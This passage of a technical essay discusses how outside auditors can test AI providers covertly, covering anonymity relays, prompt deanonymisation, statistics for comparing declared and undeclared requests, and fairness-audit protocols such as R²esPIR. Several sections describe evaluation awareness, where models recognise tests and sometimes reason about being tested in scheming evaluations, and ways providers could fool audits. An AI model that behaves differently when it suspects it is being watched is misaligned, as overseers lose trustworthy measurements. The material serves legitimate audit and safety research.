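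Tor works without the provider's help. It sends each message through three relays, usually run by volunteers, and each can identify only the computers directly before and after it. The addresses of the final relays are public, so a provider can tell that a request came through Tor and may block it or treat it with suspicion. LLM-Tor partly avoids this problem because the provider sees the service's address instead of a Tor address, but LLM-Tor can read the prompts.

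Relays hide addresses better than they hide timing. The commenter on the payment proposal cited DeepCorr, a system that matched traffic entering Tor with traffic leaving it with about 96% accuracy. This attack requires watching both ends, and a provider sees only its own, so it would need help from, for example, the university's network operator. A relay can make matching harder by delaying each message for a random time. An audit can tolerate such delays better than a person waiting for an answer can.

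### The Open Anonymity Project and ProxyGPT

Two doctoral students, Ken Liu at Stanford and Erik Chi at the University of Michigan, created the Open Anonymity Project to let people use language models anonymously. It combines blind signatures with proxies, according to Augmented Mind's *Ken Liu*. The user's software obtains blind-signed tickets and later exchanges them for short-lived API keys that the project cannot trace to the user.

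In The Brave Technologist's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, Liu said that neither the model company nor the service between the user and the company should know who sent a prompt, and that the service should not see prompts or answers. A university was paying for the service at the time, and he said they might eventually have to charge for it.

A short-lived key links all requests sent with it. An auditor would need a new key for each request to get the same unlinkability as single-use tokens.

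Liu also distinguished between questions that are sensitive because of who asks them and those whose content identifies the person. Many people might ask where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, so removing the name gives good protection. Removing the name helps much less if someone uploads a CV and then discusses their life for an hour. The content of audit prompts can also identify the sender, because few people other than auditors would write them.

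ProxyGPT uses volunteers instead of a central account. Pham, Sheffey and colleagues (2024), in *ProxyGPT*, describe a working prototype for ChatGPT and Claude:

1. The user asks a broker, over Tor, for a list of volunteers who are currently available.
2. The user chooses one and sends an encrypted prompt, which the broker can pass on but cannot read.
3. The volunteer's browser decrypts the prompt, submits it through the volunteer's own chatbot account and returns the answer.
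4. From time to time, the broker checks whether the volunteer is honest. A separate notary helps to produce a cryptographic proof that the conversation really took place with the chatbot's website.
5. Volunteers who pass such checks earn electronic coins, based on Chaum's blind signatures, which they can spend on sending prompts of their own.

This adds less than ten seconds to an answer on average. The main benefit for an auditor is that the request comes from an ordinary customer's account. But the answer may then depend on that customer's settings or on the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The auditor would also be testing the consumer chatbot, which may behave differently from the API.

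ProxyGPT lets volunteers filter out prompts they do not want to submit. The filter would often block red-teaming prompts, and if any got through, the chatbot company might suspend a volunteer who had nothing to do with the audit. The company can also identify volunteers by sending a recognisable prompt through ProxyGPT and noting which account submits it. It could even become a volunteer and read the prompts it receives, although it would not learn who wrote them.

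| Route | Who can read the prompt | Who knows the auditor's address | What the provider sees as the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious HTTP | The provider | The relay | The relay |
| Tor | The provider | The first Tor relay | A publicly listed Tor address |
| LLM-Tor | LLM-Tor and the provider | The first Tor relay | LLM-Tor |
| Open Anonymity | The provider, according to the founders | The proxy | A short-lived key |
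| ProxyGPT | The volunteer and the provider | The first Tor relay | The volunteer's account |

An auditor who joins such a service can hide among users who mostly aren't auditors, without having to persuade the provider to introduce a new credential. But the auditor gets no exemption from logging and no higher limit than other users.

The auditor must trust the service both not to record identities and to deliver the right model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 access points on six platforms and found 7 whose answers were statistically inconsistent with those of the reference model. An auditor who used one of these might blame the provider for another model's mistakes. The test uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models give characteristic and repeatable wrong answers. Once the auditor has collected reference answers, each check costs about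 $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, so it makes sense to repeat it during the audit.

### How well prompts identify their authors

Two of ProxyGPT's designers later studied how much the text of a prompt reveals, a question the system had left open. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) assumed that a trustworthy proxy had removed every address, name and time, then tried to identify the writers from the prompts alone.

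The researchers used two collections of real conversations. WildChat contained about 172,500 general conversations with OpenAI's models from some 25,000 users. SWE-Chat contained almost 4,000 conversations between 146 software developers and AI coding agents. The prompts were short, with a median of 45 words per conversation in WildChat and 58 in SWE-Chat. WildChat did not include names, so the researchers attributed conversations to the same person if the disguised IP address and two browser headers matched.

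The researchers treated the most recent quarter of each collection as conversations sent anonymously, and the earlier ones as conversations the provider already had under people's names. They used an embedding model to turn each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. In the simplest attack, they compared an anonymous conversation with all the known ones and attributed it to whoever wrote the closest match, if the match was close enough.

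Some of the anonymous users had no earlier conversations, so any name the attacks gave them would be wrong. Pham and colleagues set the threshold so that the attacks wrongly named at most 10% of these users (a 10% false acceptance rate). At this threshold, the attacks correctly identified at least one conversation for about 50 to 75% of the roughly 30 coding users with a known history. In WildChat, they did so for up to about 10% of 500 to 1,500 users. Random guessing succeeded for at most 5% of the coding users and 1% of the WildChat users.

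If 1,000 known WildChat users and 1,000 newcomers sent anonymous conversations, the method would correctly name about 100 of the known users and wrongly name up to 100 newcomers. A match would therefore justify a closer look but prove little. The result for coding users is stronger, though it comes from a very small group. Developers tend to return to the same projects, which may explain much of the difference, even though the researchers removed file paths, web addresses and project names.

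A provider can also group anonymous conversations by author without knowing any names. Pham and colleagues measured this with the BCubed F score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines two proportions. Suppose a group of ten conversations includes six of the twelve that one person wrote. For each of those six, 60% of the group has the same author and the group includes 50% of that author's conversations, so the combined score is about 0.55. The clustering methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 for the coding users and 0.4 to 0.5 for WildChat, while simple baselines such as random groups scored 0.1 to 0.3.

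Two programs that rewrote the prompts did not substantially reduce the share of users whom the attack identified, because one recognisable conversation is enough to identify a user. One program made every prompt more formal. The other, which Open Anonymity uses, replaced names with placeholders and removed emoji, signatures and unusual phrases. The researchers' own defence added a misleading final message about a random subject, such as beekeeping. It disrupted the clustering more than the other methods did, but the attack still identified about the same share of users, and a provider that knew about the defence could look for the added message. A fourth method made the conversations unintelligible, yet the attack still identified about 40 to 50% of the coding users.

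The study covered ordinary users, not auditors, and excluded much of the traffic that most resembles an audit. When several WildChat users had sent conversations with the same first or last 50 characters, the researchers removed them all, since most came from automated programs. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a provider would identify an auditor by name. They suggest, however, that auditors should not develop test questions in an account under their own name, because this would give the provider earlier texts to compare with the audit.

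### Why audit prompts stand out

A provider can infer from the prompts that a request is a test, even without the auditor's name. Audits often repeat one template with small changes, use items from published benchmarks or ask about a single subject thousands of times. A provider can check requests for exact matches with known benchmark questions, which takes almost no computing time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a similar danger for tests of whether a company offers the model it advertises. A dishonest company could recognise specially constructed queries and send only those to the advertised model.

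A language model can also recognise tests that aren't on any list. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The model identified 98.9 to 100% of the conversations in every category of traditional test, and wrongly labelled 5.38% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or instructions to produce a file called solution.py.

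In the earlier case of 2,000 tests among 100,000 requests that share a privilege, a provider with these error rates would flag almost all the tests and about 5,270 other requests. Tests would make up about 27% of the flagged requests, compared with 2% of all requests. The calculation may overstate the danger, because the ordinary conversations came from ChatGPT and excluded API traffic. Companies that use the API often test their own products, and their requests may look much like an auditor's.

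### Regrouping 5,000 questions by their wording

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's advice on loans depends on the applicant's name. The auditor fills in a template with every combination of ten names, five ages, ten occupations and ten amounts, which gives 5,000 questions such as "Maria, aged 30, works as a nurse and wants to borrow $8,000 for a car. Should the bank approve the loan? Answer yes or no." The auditor sends the questions through a relay in random order over a month, each with a separate unlinkable token. In the same month, other customers send 95,000 requests with the same kind of token.

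If a provider sorts all 100,000 prompts by their last 50 characters, an auditor's 5,000 questions will form one group because they all end the same way. The provider then knows that these requests belong together, even though their tokens remain unlinkable.

The provider can't tell that the 5,000 loan questions are an audit just because they are similar. An online shop might also send 8,000 product descriptions, each ending with the same request for a German translation. But the loan questions describe only 500 different applications, each under ten names. A bank would rarely receive the same application from ten people, so the pattern strongly suggests a test for discrimination.

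The provider could act before the end of the month. If it noticed the pattern after 50 questions, it could prepare special answers for the remaining 4,950. An exemption from logging might not prevent this, since the provider could count how often each ending occurs without storing the prompts.

### When the model itself recognises a test

Even if the provider never looks for tests, the model processes every prompt and may behave differently when one looks like a test. Researchers discuss this possibility as evaluation awareness, and no credential can prevent it.

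In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to tell whether each conversation they read came from a test or ordinary use. There were 413 test conversations and 333 ordinary ones. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen test conversation a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

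These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what the models would notice unprompted, though this assumes the models answer honestly. The ordinary conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any provider's real traffic.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using a model's internal calculations. The classifier's AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models examined. The models therefore represent the difference internally, but this alone does not show that the representation affects their answers.

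The reasoning that models write before they answer provides more direct evidence. Williams and colleagues found that in 1.2 to 26.8% of tests for misbehaviour such as scheming, GPT-5.2 explicitly wrote that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of ordinary conversations. They also judged that such reasoning affected its decisions more often in these tests than in simulations built from real conversations. They found no such statements in their tests of ability.

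A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about its own measurements, which compare how often the Beam model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real use. To make the same comparison, an auditor would need access to the model's reasoning and to ordinary traffic, and an outsider often has neither.

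An audit can give representative results even if the model suspects it is being tested. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, some real tasks also lead models to suspect a test. If an audit uses the same mixture of tasks as real customers, this suspicion should arise about as often as it does in normal use. The greater risk of misleading results comes from questions that hardly any customer would ask.

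### What it costs to disguise a test

The loan auditor could have a language model paraphrase all 5,000 questions. The last 50 characters would then differ, but an embedding model could still group the questions by subject. If the auditor sent all 5,000 in one month and ordinary customers sent 200 loan questions a month, a loan question would have a 96% chance of being a test. Spreading the audit over ten months, at 500 questions a month, would reduce this to 71%. But the provider might change the model during that time, and the first answers would then not be comparable with the last.

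Paraphrasing also makes the comparison less precise. Suppose the auditor submits 500 applications twice, changing only the name. The answers differ for 40 applications, and 32 of these differences favour the first name. If names made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 5,500 audits. Now suppose the two versions are also worded differently, which changes the answers for another 100 applications, half in each direction. The first name now does better in 82 cases and worse in 58. Its net advantage is still 24 applications, but a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 20 audits.

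The auditor can assign the paraphrases at random, so that neither name gets more favourable wording on average, and send more questions to recover the lost precision. But a larger audit is easier to notice. It may be better to leave the sentences about the applicant unchanged and place them in different kinds of documents, such as an email from a loan officer or a longer list of applications.

Automatic methods for making tests more realistic have a similar drawback. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a situation to test another. At each step, the first model proposed several messages, and the model under test criticised them and picked the one that looked most like real use. The model under test then compared a complete test with a real conversation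 and chose the more realistic one. The share of comparisons that the test won rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5, but perfectly disguised tests would win about half the time.

The revised tests also strayed further from what the researchers meant to examine, especially with GPT-5.5. The specific aim of the test came up much less often in its criticism than in Claude Opus 4.8's. Because each model helped rewrite its own test, different models no longer faced the same situations, which makes it harder to rank them. An outside auditor who used this method through the provider's API would also reveal drafts of the test to the provider. A different model could give the criticism, but it might be worse at judging what seems realistic to the model under test.

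Real prompts need less disguise than traditional tests. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a newer model write the next answer. On all three of their measures, the rate at which the model recognized a test was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in ordinary use, whereas traditional tests were much further away. Outside auditors don't have these conversations, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Their estimates of how often a model would misbehave after release were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time.

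A provider could easily recognise WildChat prompts because the collection is public. An auditor would do better to collect unpublished prompts from people who agree to share them. The AI Security Institute drew on its own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build realistic tasks.

Real prompts suit an audit of how often a model makes mistakes in everyday use. They are less useful for the loan audit, because real applications differ in many ways besides the name, so the auditor would have to edit them to make a fair comparison. They are also inefficient for finding rare dangers. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. A red-teaming group therefore still has to write many of its own prompts, which may be the easiest to recognise.

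## Testing whether declared and undeclared requests get different answers

If an auditor's requests look like customers' requests, the auditor can test for special treatment by sending some questions as declared requests and comparable ones as undeclared requests, paying for the undeclared ones with the same unlinkable tokens customers use. If the provider has a defeat device, the two sets of answers should differ.

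### Running the comparison

The simplest version has four steps:

1. The auditor writes a pool of questions with known answers and splits it at random into two halves.
2. The auditor sends one half through the declared account and the other half undeclared, during the same hours and with the same settings.
3. Someone who does not know which channel an answer came from marks it right or wrong.
4. The auditor compares the share of right answers in the two channels.

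Because the split is random, one half can be harder than the other only by chance. The auditor could remove this difference by sending every question through both channels, but the provider could then match the copies. If the declared copy arrives first, the provider can recognise the undeclared copy and repeat its special answer, so both channels return the same answer. The auditor should therefore send all the undeclared copies first. A provider that keeps logs could still look up what it told the supposed customer and repeat that in the declared test, but the declared test would then accurately show the answers customers get.

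### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the model answers a share p₁ of declared questions correctly and a share p₂ of undeclared ones. The number of questions needed in each channel is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so an honest provider has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the given size.

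| Right answers, declared | Right answers, undeclared | Questions per channel |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 290 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% | 78% | 6,500 |
| 80% | 79% | 25,600 |
| 99% | 98% | 2,300 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of questions needed, so rate limits matter. In the earlier example, ordinary customers could collect 5,000 tokens a month. An auditor with the same allowance would need a second month to send 6,500 undeclared questions, and the provider might update the model in between.

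Sending the same questions through both channels can considerably reduce the number of questions needed. About 2,000 questions, each sent twice, would be enough if the true accuracy rates are 80% and 78% and the model is right in only one channel for 10% of questions.

Audits for discrimination need more questions because they compare the gap between groups in declared requests with the gap in undeclared ones. Suppose a model approves 55% of men's loans and 45% of women's for ordinary customers, but 50% of each when it detects a test. The auditor needs about 780 questions for each combination of sex and request type, or more than 3,100 altogether.

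The provider can also make the difference smaller. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a dishonest provider that switches models at random for only some requests. If a provider raised its accuracy from 70% to 80% on only half of the declared questions, its overall accuracy on declared questions would be 75%, and the auditor would need about 1,250 questions per channel instead of 290. If the provider instead recognised 30% of the undeclared requests from their wording and gave them the same special answers as declared ones, the auditor would need about 570 per channel. If it recognised all of them, the auditor could not detect the difference with any number of questions.

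An audit that finds no difference is therefore informative only if the provider treated the undeclared requests as customers' requests. If it did, an auditor who sent 6,500 questions through each channel and got 80% right answers in both could rule out a difference in accuracy of more than about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence.

### Innocent causes of a difference

Even a large and reliable difference does not prove that the provider meant to deceive anyone. It could have several other causes:

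- The provider updated the model while the audit was running.
- It routed the two accounts to different servers, perhaps with different hardware or a compressed version of the model.
- It applied different default settings, such as a hidden instruction at the start of each conversation or a different temperature, which controls how random the answers are.
- It relaxed a safety filter for the declared account so that the auditor could work without being blocked.
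- The answers differed by chance. If an auditor compares 20 separate subjects at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference even if the provider treats both channels identically.

Such differences are common among companies that serve the same openly available model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that a third of the Llama services they tested deviated from the version Meta published. *KBF*, the earlier study of 28 access points, cites a method that could distinguish the two services in 14 of 15 pairs running the same model. In another study it cites, the services in 10 of 34 such pairs differed more from each other than different models did. Two accounts with one provider should get more similar service than accounts with two companies, but an auditor cannot assume that the service will be identical.

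The auditor can measure normal variation by splitting the undeclared requests into several groups and comparing the groups with each other. If ordinary accounts differ from one another by three points, a three-point difference from the declared account means little. Alternating between the channels every few minutes ensures that a model update affects both. An auditor who sends all the undeclared copies first can't alternate, and so needs to send a small batch of new undeclared questions at the end to check whether the model has changed.

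Open-ended answers need a different comparison, because two honest answers to the same question are rarely identical. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends collecting repeated answers and comparing their whole distributions with a two-sample test. Such a test measures whether answers from different channels are less alike than answers from the same channel. It can detect changes that a right-or-wrong score would miss, but it also picks up harmless changes in style.

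*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, shows what it takes to allow for harmless changes. The method looks for providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. It measures how unlikely the advertised model would be to give each answer, corrects for any shift that affects all the answers, and counts the remaining outliers. The researchers ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chose a threshold that an honest provider using any of them would exceed in at most 5% of audits.

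In each simulated audit, the auditor sent 200 requests and the provider answered 10% of them with another model. API-TAIL detected the substitution in 33% to 100% of these audits, depending on the model and the length of the answers. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of audits. Two earlier tests of differences between texts, adapted and given the same tolerance for legitimate settings, detected almost none of the substitutions in short answers.

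API-TAIL requires a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders cannot use it on models available only through an API. Its results still suggest that auditors should choose a specific outcome in advance, such as right answers or refusals, instead of looking for any difference in the text.

### Why one audit channel is not enough

In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor who has only a dedicated audit interface cannot detect a provider that manipulates its answers there. The provider knows the questions and the measure of fairness, so it can return its real answers if they would pass and substitute passing answers if they would not. The auditor sees acceptable answers in both cases and has nothing to compare them with. Asking more questions does not help, because the provider can manipulate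 those answers too.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested a related problem on 1,500 small classifiers. A simulated developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different, similar input, and a program tried to detect this. When the program saw only the reported yes-or-no answers, it did no better than chance, however much data or computing power it had. Seeing the model's internal calculations helped. When the task was only to estimate a fairness gap, asking more questions generally helped more than internal access. The program was not given answers to undeclared requests for comparison, so the experiment does not show that outsiders always need internal access to catch manipulation.

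Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues propose adding a second source that the provider has not prepared for the audit, such as the public website. Researchers did something similar during the 2024 European Parliament elections and found large discrepancies between what TikTok's official API returned and what users saw.

The second source need not match the audit interface perfectly. Suppose the audit interface for a recruitment program has a field for the applicant's sex, but the public website accepts only a CV. The auditor can guess the sex from the first name. Some guesses will be wrong, so the two sources will disagree in a few cases even if the provider is honest. If the auditor knows how often wrong guesses cause disagreement, a higher rate suggests manipulation.

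Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The model gave women a positive result only 24% as often as men, and the pass mark was 80%. The simulated provider changed 32% of women's negative results to positive in the audit interface, which was enough to pass. The researchers report a 70% chance of detecting the changes by cross-checking 127 of 750 queries, using name guesses that were right 94.2% of the time.

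That figure is hard to reconcile with the formula in the same paper. An honest provider should produce about 7 mismatches in 127 checks, and the formula predicts about 43 for a dishonest one, a difference an auditor would almost never miss. The formula may overstate the number because it treats every cross-checked answer as open to manipulation, while the provider changes only the answers for women. Either way, the experiment supports the claim that an imperfect second source can be useful.

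Undeclared API requests match declared ones much more closely than a website does, because the auditor can send exactly the same text both ways. The remaining mismatches come mostly from the model's randomness. The auditor should measure these by repeating undeclared requests rather than rely on the provider's estimate. The paper proves that a provider with influence over the assumed error rate can set it high enough to hide the manipulation.

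### Prior knowledge and changes after the audit

An auditor without a second channel can check answers against independent knowledge of what they should be. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) show that this knowledge is useless if the provider has it too, because the provider can then choose answers that look fair and match what the auditor expects.

A private set of questions with known answers works better. A provider that changes answers to appear fair will usually make some of them wrong, and too many errors will make the auditor suspicious. But an honest provider's model also makes errors. In experiments with audits of 100 to 5,000 questions, the amount of unfairness a provider could hide fell to zero for an easy task, recognising smiles in photographs. For harder tasks, the provider could still hide some unfairness however large the audit was, because the auditor had to tolerate more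 mistakes. The problem is worse for language models because many of the questions put to them have no single right answer.

Providers can also change their models after the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a provider must keep its answers to the audited questions, since the auditor could ask them again, but can change all its other answers. The paper proves that if a model can fit any set of answers, no method of choosing the questions protects against this better than random sampling.

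Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company can widen the gap between two groups by changing its answers in unaudited cases. The gap can grow by at least (N − B)/s, where N is the number of cases whose answers the company could change to widen the gap, B is the number of audited cases, and s is the size of the larger group. Suppose a company assesses 1,000 people, 500 in each group, and approves 200 in each. It could widen the gap by approving the 300 rejected members of one group and rejecting the 200 approved members of the other, so N is 500. Even after an audit of 100 cases, it could create a gap of 80 percentage points in approval rates.

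This is a worst case, and a real company probably wouldn't go that far. But it gives auditors a reason to keep sending a few new undeclared questions after the declared audit ends. If any customer could be an auditor, the provider can't safely change its answers once the report is out.

### Hiding the audit among other questions

Godinot and colleagues take a different approach in their work on oblivious audits. Their protocol, R²esPIR, lets the provider know that an audit is under way but hides which answers the auditor will examine:

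1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of questions, the candidate set.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a short code that commits it to the table, so that it cannot change an answer later.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of reading an entry without revealing which one.
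4. The auditor calculates the fairness gap from this subset and decides whether the provider passes.

Private information retrieval relies on encryption that lets the provider calculate with encrypted numbers. Suppose the table has three answers, yes, no and yes, stored as 1, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts 0, 0 and 1, where the 1 marks the wanted entry. In a toy version, all arithmetic is modulo 1,000 and the auditor's secret number is 7. To encrypt 0, the auditor picks a random number a and sends it with b, which is 7 × a plus a small error. To encrypt 1, the auditor also adds 500 to b.

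| Entry | a | Error | b | Hidden number | Provider's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | 2 | 863 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 410 | −1 | 869 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 256 | 3 | 295 | 1 | 1 |

The provider sees only the values of a and b. It multiplies each pair by its own answer and adds up the results, which gives 379 and 158. The auditor computes 158 − 7 × 379 and gets 505, which is close to 500, so the third answer is yes. If the answer had been no, the result would have been 2, which is close to 0. The real scheme replaces the 7 with a long list of secret numbers, which the provider cannot feasibly work out from the messages.

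Retrieval is fast. A query took 1.1 milliseconds on a 128-kilobyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, so an auditor could fetch 400 answers in under half a second. A query took 117 milliseconds on a one-gigabyte table and 3.6 seconds on an eight-gigabyte table. These times exclude preparation, which includes running the model on the whole candidate set.

### How many answers the provider has to change

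Let d be the gap in approval rates between two groups and ε the largest gap the auditor accepts. In an ordinary audit the provider knows every question, and to pass it has to change at least

(d − ε) × n_min

answers, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit. With 400 questions split evenly between the groups, n_min is 200. If the gap exceeds the limit by 0.01, the provider needs to change only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers.

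The example shows that meeting a strict pass mark may require little manipulation, but an excess this small has little statistical meaning. If the model approves about half of each group, the gap measured in an audit of 400 people typically varies by about 0.05 by chance.

Under R²esPIR, the provider does not know which answers the auditor will read, so it has to reduce the gap in the whole candidate set and leave a margin for an unlucky sample. To pass with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to change

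(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. If the auditor draws the same 400 questions from 2,000 candidates and the provider wants a 95% chance of passing, the formula gives 220 changes. The provider would therefore change 11% of all answers instead of 0.5%. However, the proof shows only that 220 changes are sufficient, so a provider might manage with fewer.

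To detect the changes, the auditor includes some check questions whose true answers it already knows. If the provider changes m of n answers, the chance that at least one of k check questions exposes it is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ,

where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a check question. The published results correspond to a q of 0.8. For R²esPIR, n is the size of the candidate set.

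### Checking the reported doubling in detection

Godinot and colleagues applied these formulas to seven combinations of a dataset and a protected characteristic, and reported that R²esPIR often roughly doubled the chance of detection. With 50 check questions, the chance rose from 68% to 90% for race in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. It rose only from 1.5% to 2.8% for language in HateDay, a collection of Twitter posts. The smaller language group made up 8% of the HateDay candidates, and the gap the provider had to hide was tiny, so it had to change very few answers.

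The doubling depends on an assumption about how much of the gap the provider removes. The researchers set the limit at half of the original gap, so in an ordinary audit the provider removes only half. Under R²esPIR, the formula adds a safety margin. For sex in the credit card data, this margin is √(2 ln 20 / 2,675), or about 0.047, while the limit is 0.014. The provider would have to reduce the gap below zero, which is impossible. In such cases the researchers counted the changes needed to remove the whole gap. They say this happened in some of their settings, but the same calculation shows that it happened in all seven.

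For the credit data, the candidate set has 13,500 people, including 5,350 in the smaller group. The audit has 6,750 people, including 2,675 in the smaller group. The original gap is 0.028.

- In an ordinary audit, removing half takes 0.014 × 2,675 ≈ 38 changes in 6,750 answers, or 0.56%.
- Under R²esPIR, removing the whole gap takes 0.028 × 5,350 ≈ 150 changes in 13,500 answers, or 1.1%. (The paper gives 152, presumably from an unrounded gap.)
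- Under R²esPIR, removing half takes 0.014 × 5,350 ≈ 75 changes in 13,500 answers, or 0.56%.

Detection depends on the proportion of answers the provider changes, so enlarging the candidate set does not help by itself. The table compares the chances of detection when the auditor uses 50 check questions.

| Data | Ordinary audit, half the gap removed | R²esPIR, whole gap removed | R²esPIR, half the gap removed |
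|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 68% | 90% | 68% |
| Credit cards, sex | 20% | 36% | 20% |
| HateDay, language | 1.5% | 2.8% | 1.4% |

A provider that removed only half would risk failing, because the gap in the candidate set would be exactly at the limit and a random sample would exceed it about half the time. A cautious provider would remove somewhat more. For instance, if the credit model gave a positive result for 15% of people, a standard approximation suggests that about 104 changes would give the provider an 80% chance of passing. The auditor would then detect the manipulation about 27% of the time, and hiding the audit set would raise the chance of detection by about a third instead of nearly doubling it.

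Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the answers to the check questions either from paid human workers or from the provider's public API. Human answers show what is correct, which may differ from the model's answer. The credit model was right about 82% of the time, so an honest provider would disagree with perfect human answers on about 9 of 50 check questions. To detect changed answers reliably, the auditor therefore has to send undeclared requests and collect the answers the model gives ordinary customers.

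These requests can also reveal the check questions. If the auditor sends them before the audit, the provider can search its logs for questions that also appear in the candidate set and leave those answers unchanged. If the auditor sends them afterwards, the provider can recognise them as they arrive and repeat the answers in its table. An exemption from logging would solve this if the auditor sent the check questions before the provider saw the candidate set, the provider honoured the exemption, and enough customers shared it.

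### Whether R²esPIR could work for open-ended text

The retrieval method could store written answers as well as yes-or-no labels. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 words each would be about 60 megabytes, within the range of the published tests, though fetching a long answer would transfer more data than fetching a label. An auditor could then classify each answer, for example as a refusal or a harmful instruction, and compare the rates. Godinot and colleagues say their approach extends to other measures if they can calculate how much one changed answer affects the result.

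Randomness in the model's answers is a greater obstacle, because the provider could generate ten answers to every candidate question and store the safest. Each stored answer would be a genuine output of the model, so a check question with a single known answer could not prove that the provider had cheated. The auditor would have to ask each check question many times through ordinary access and compare how often the model gave a harmful answer. Requiring the provider to remove the randomness would make the answers easier to check, but customers might not use the model that way.

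The provider also sees the entire candidate set in advance. It could answer every question in it with a more cautious model, or train its model on those questions before the next audit, much as Meta cleaned up the search results it expected regulators to see. R²esPIR also requires the auditor to fix every question beforehand, so a red-teaming group could not read one answer before deciding what to try next, as it usually does.

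Encrypted inference would avoid the shared list by letting the provider run its model on an encrypted question without reading it. But the provider would have to do encrypted calculations for every layer of the model, whereas retrieving a stored answer takes a single matrix multiplication. Some models would also need modifications. Godinot and colleagues therefore regard a fixed candidate set as a practical compromise.

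### Credentials and private retrieval compared

| | Undeclared requests with anonymous credentials | R²esPIR |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | The provider accepts the tokens, and many customers have to use them too | The provider answers all the candidate questions and runs the retrieval software |
| What the provider knows | Every question, and possibly which ones are tests | Every candidate question and that an audit is under way, but not which answers the auditor reads |
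| Cost of answers | One answer for each test question | One answer for each candidate question, including those the auditor never reads |
| Coverage | Any question, including follow-ups, on the service that customers use | A fixed list of questions with answers that the auditor can score |
| Main weakness | The provider may recognise the requests | The provider can prepare special answers for the whole list |

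Unlike anonymous tokens, R²esPIR doesn't require ordinary customers to change how they pay. Godinot and colleagues assume that a regulator can impose the protocol. A regulator would find it much harder to make customers adopt anonymous tokens. But R²esPIR may require the provider to produce far more answers. If each answer costs one cent and the auditor hides 6,500 questions in a set of 65,000, the provider spends $650 instead of $65. This is affordable for short answers but could become expensive for tests of long tasks.

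R²esPIR is best suited to a bank's lending model or a recruitment program, where the inputs have a standard format and the same input always produces the same decision. Comparing declared and undeclared requests is more useful for a chatbot whose answers vary and whose auditors need to ask new questions. A regulator could also use both methods, with R²esPIR for the main audit and anonymous tokens for the check questions. Fifty undeclared requests would add little to total traffic, although the provider might still recognise them from their text.
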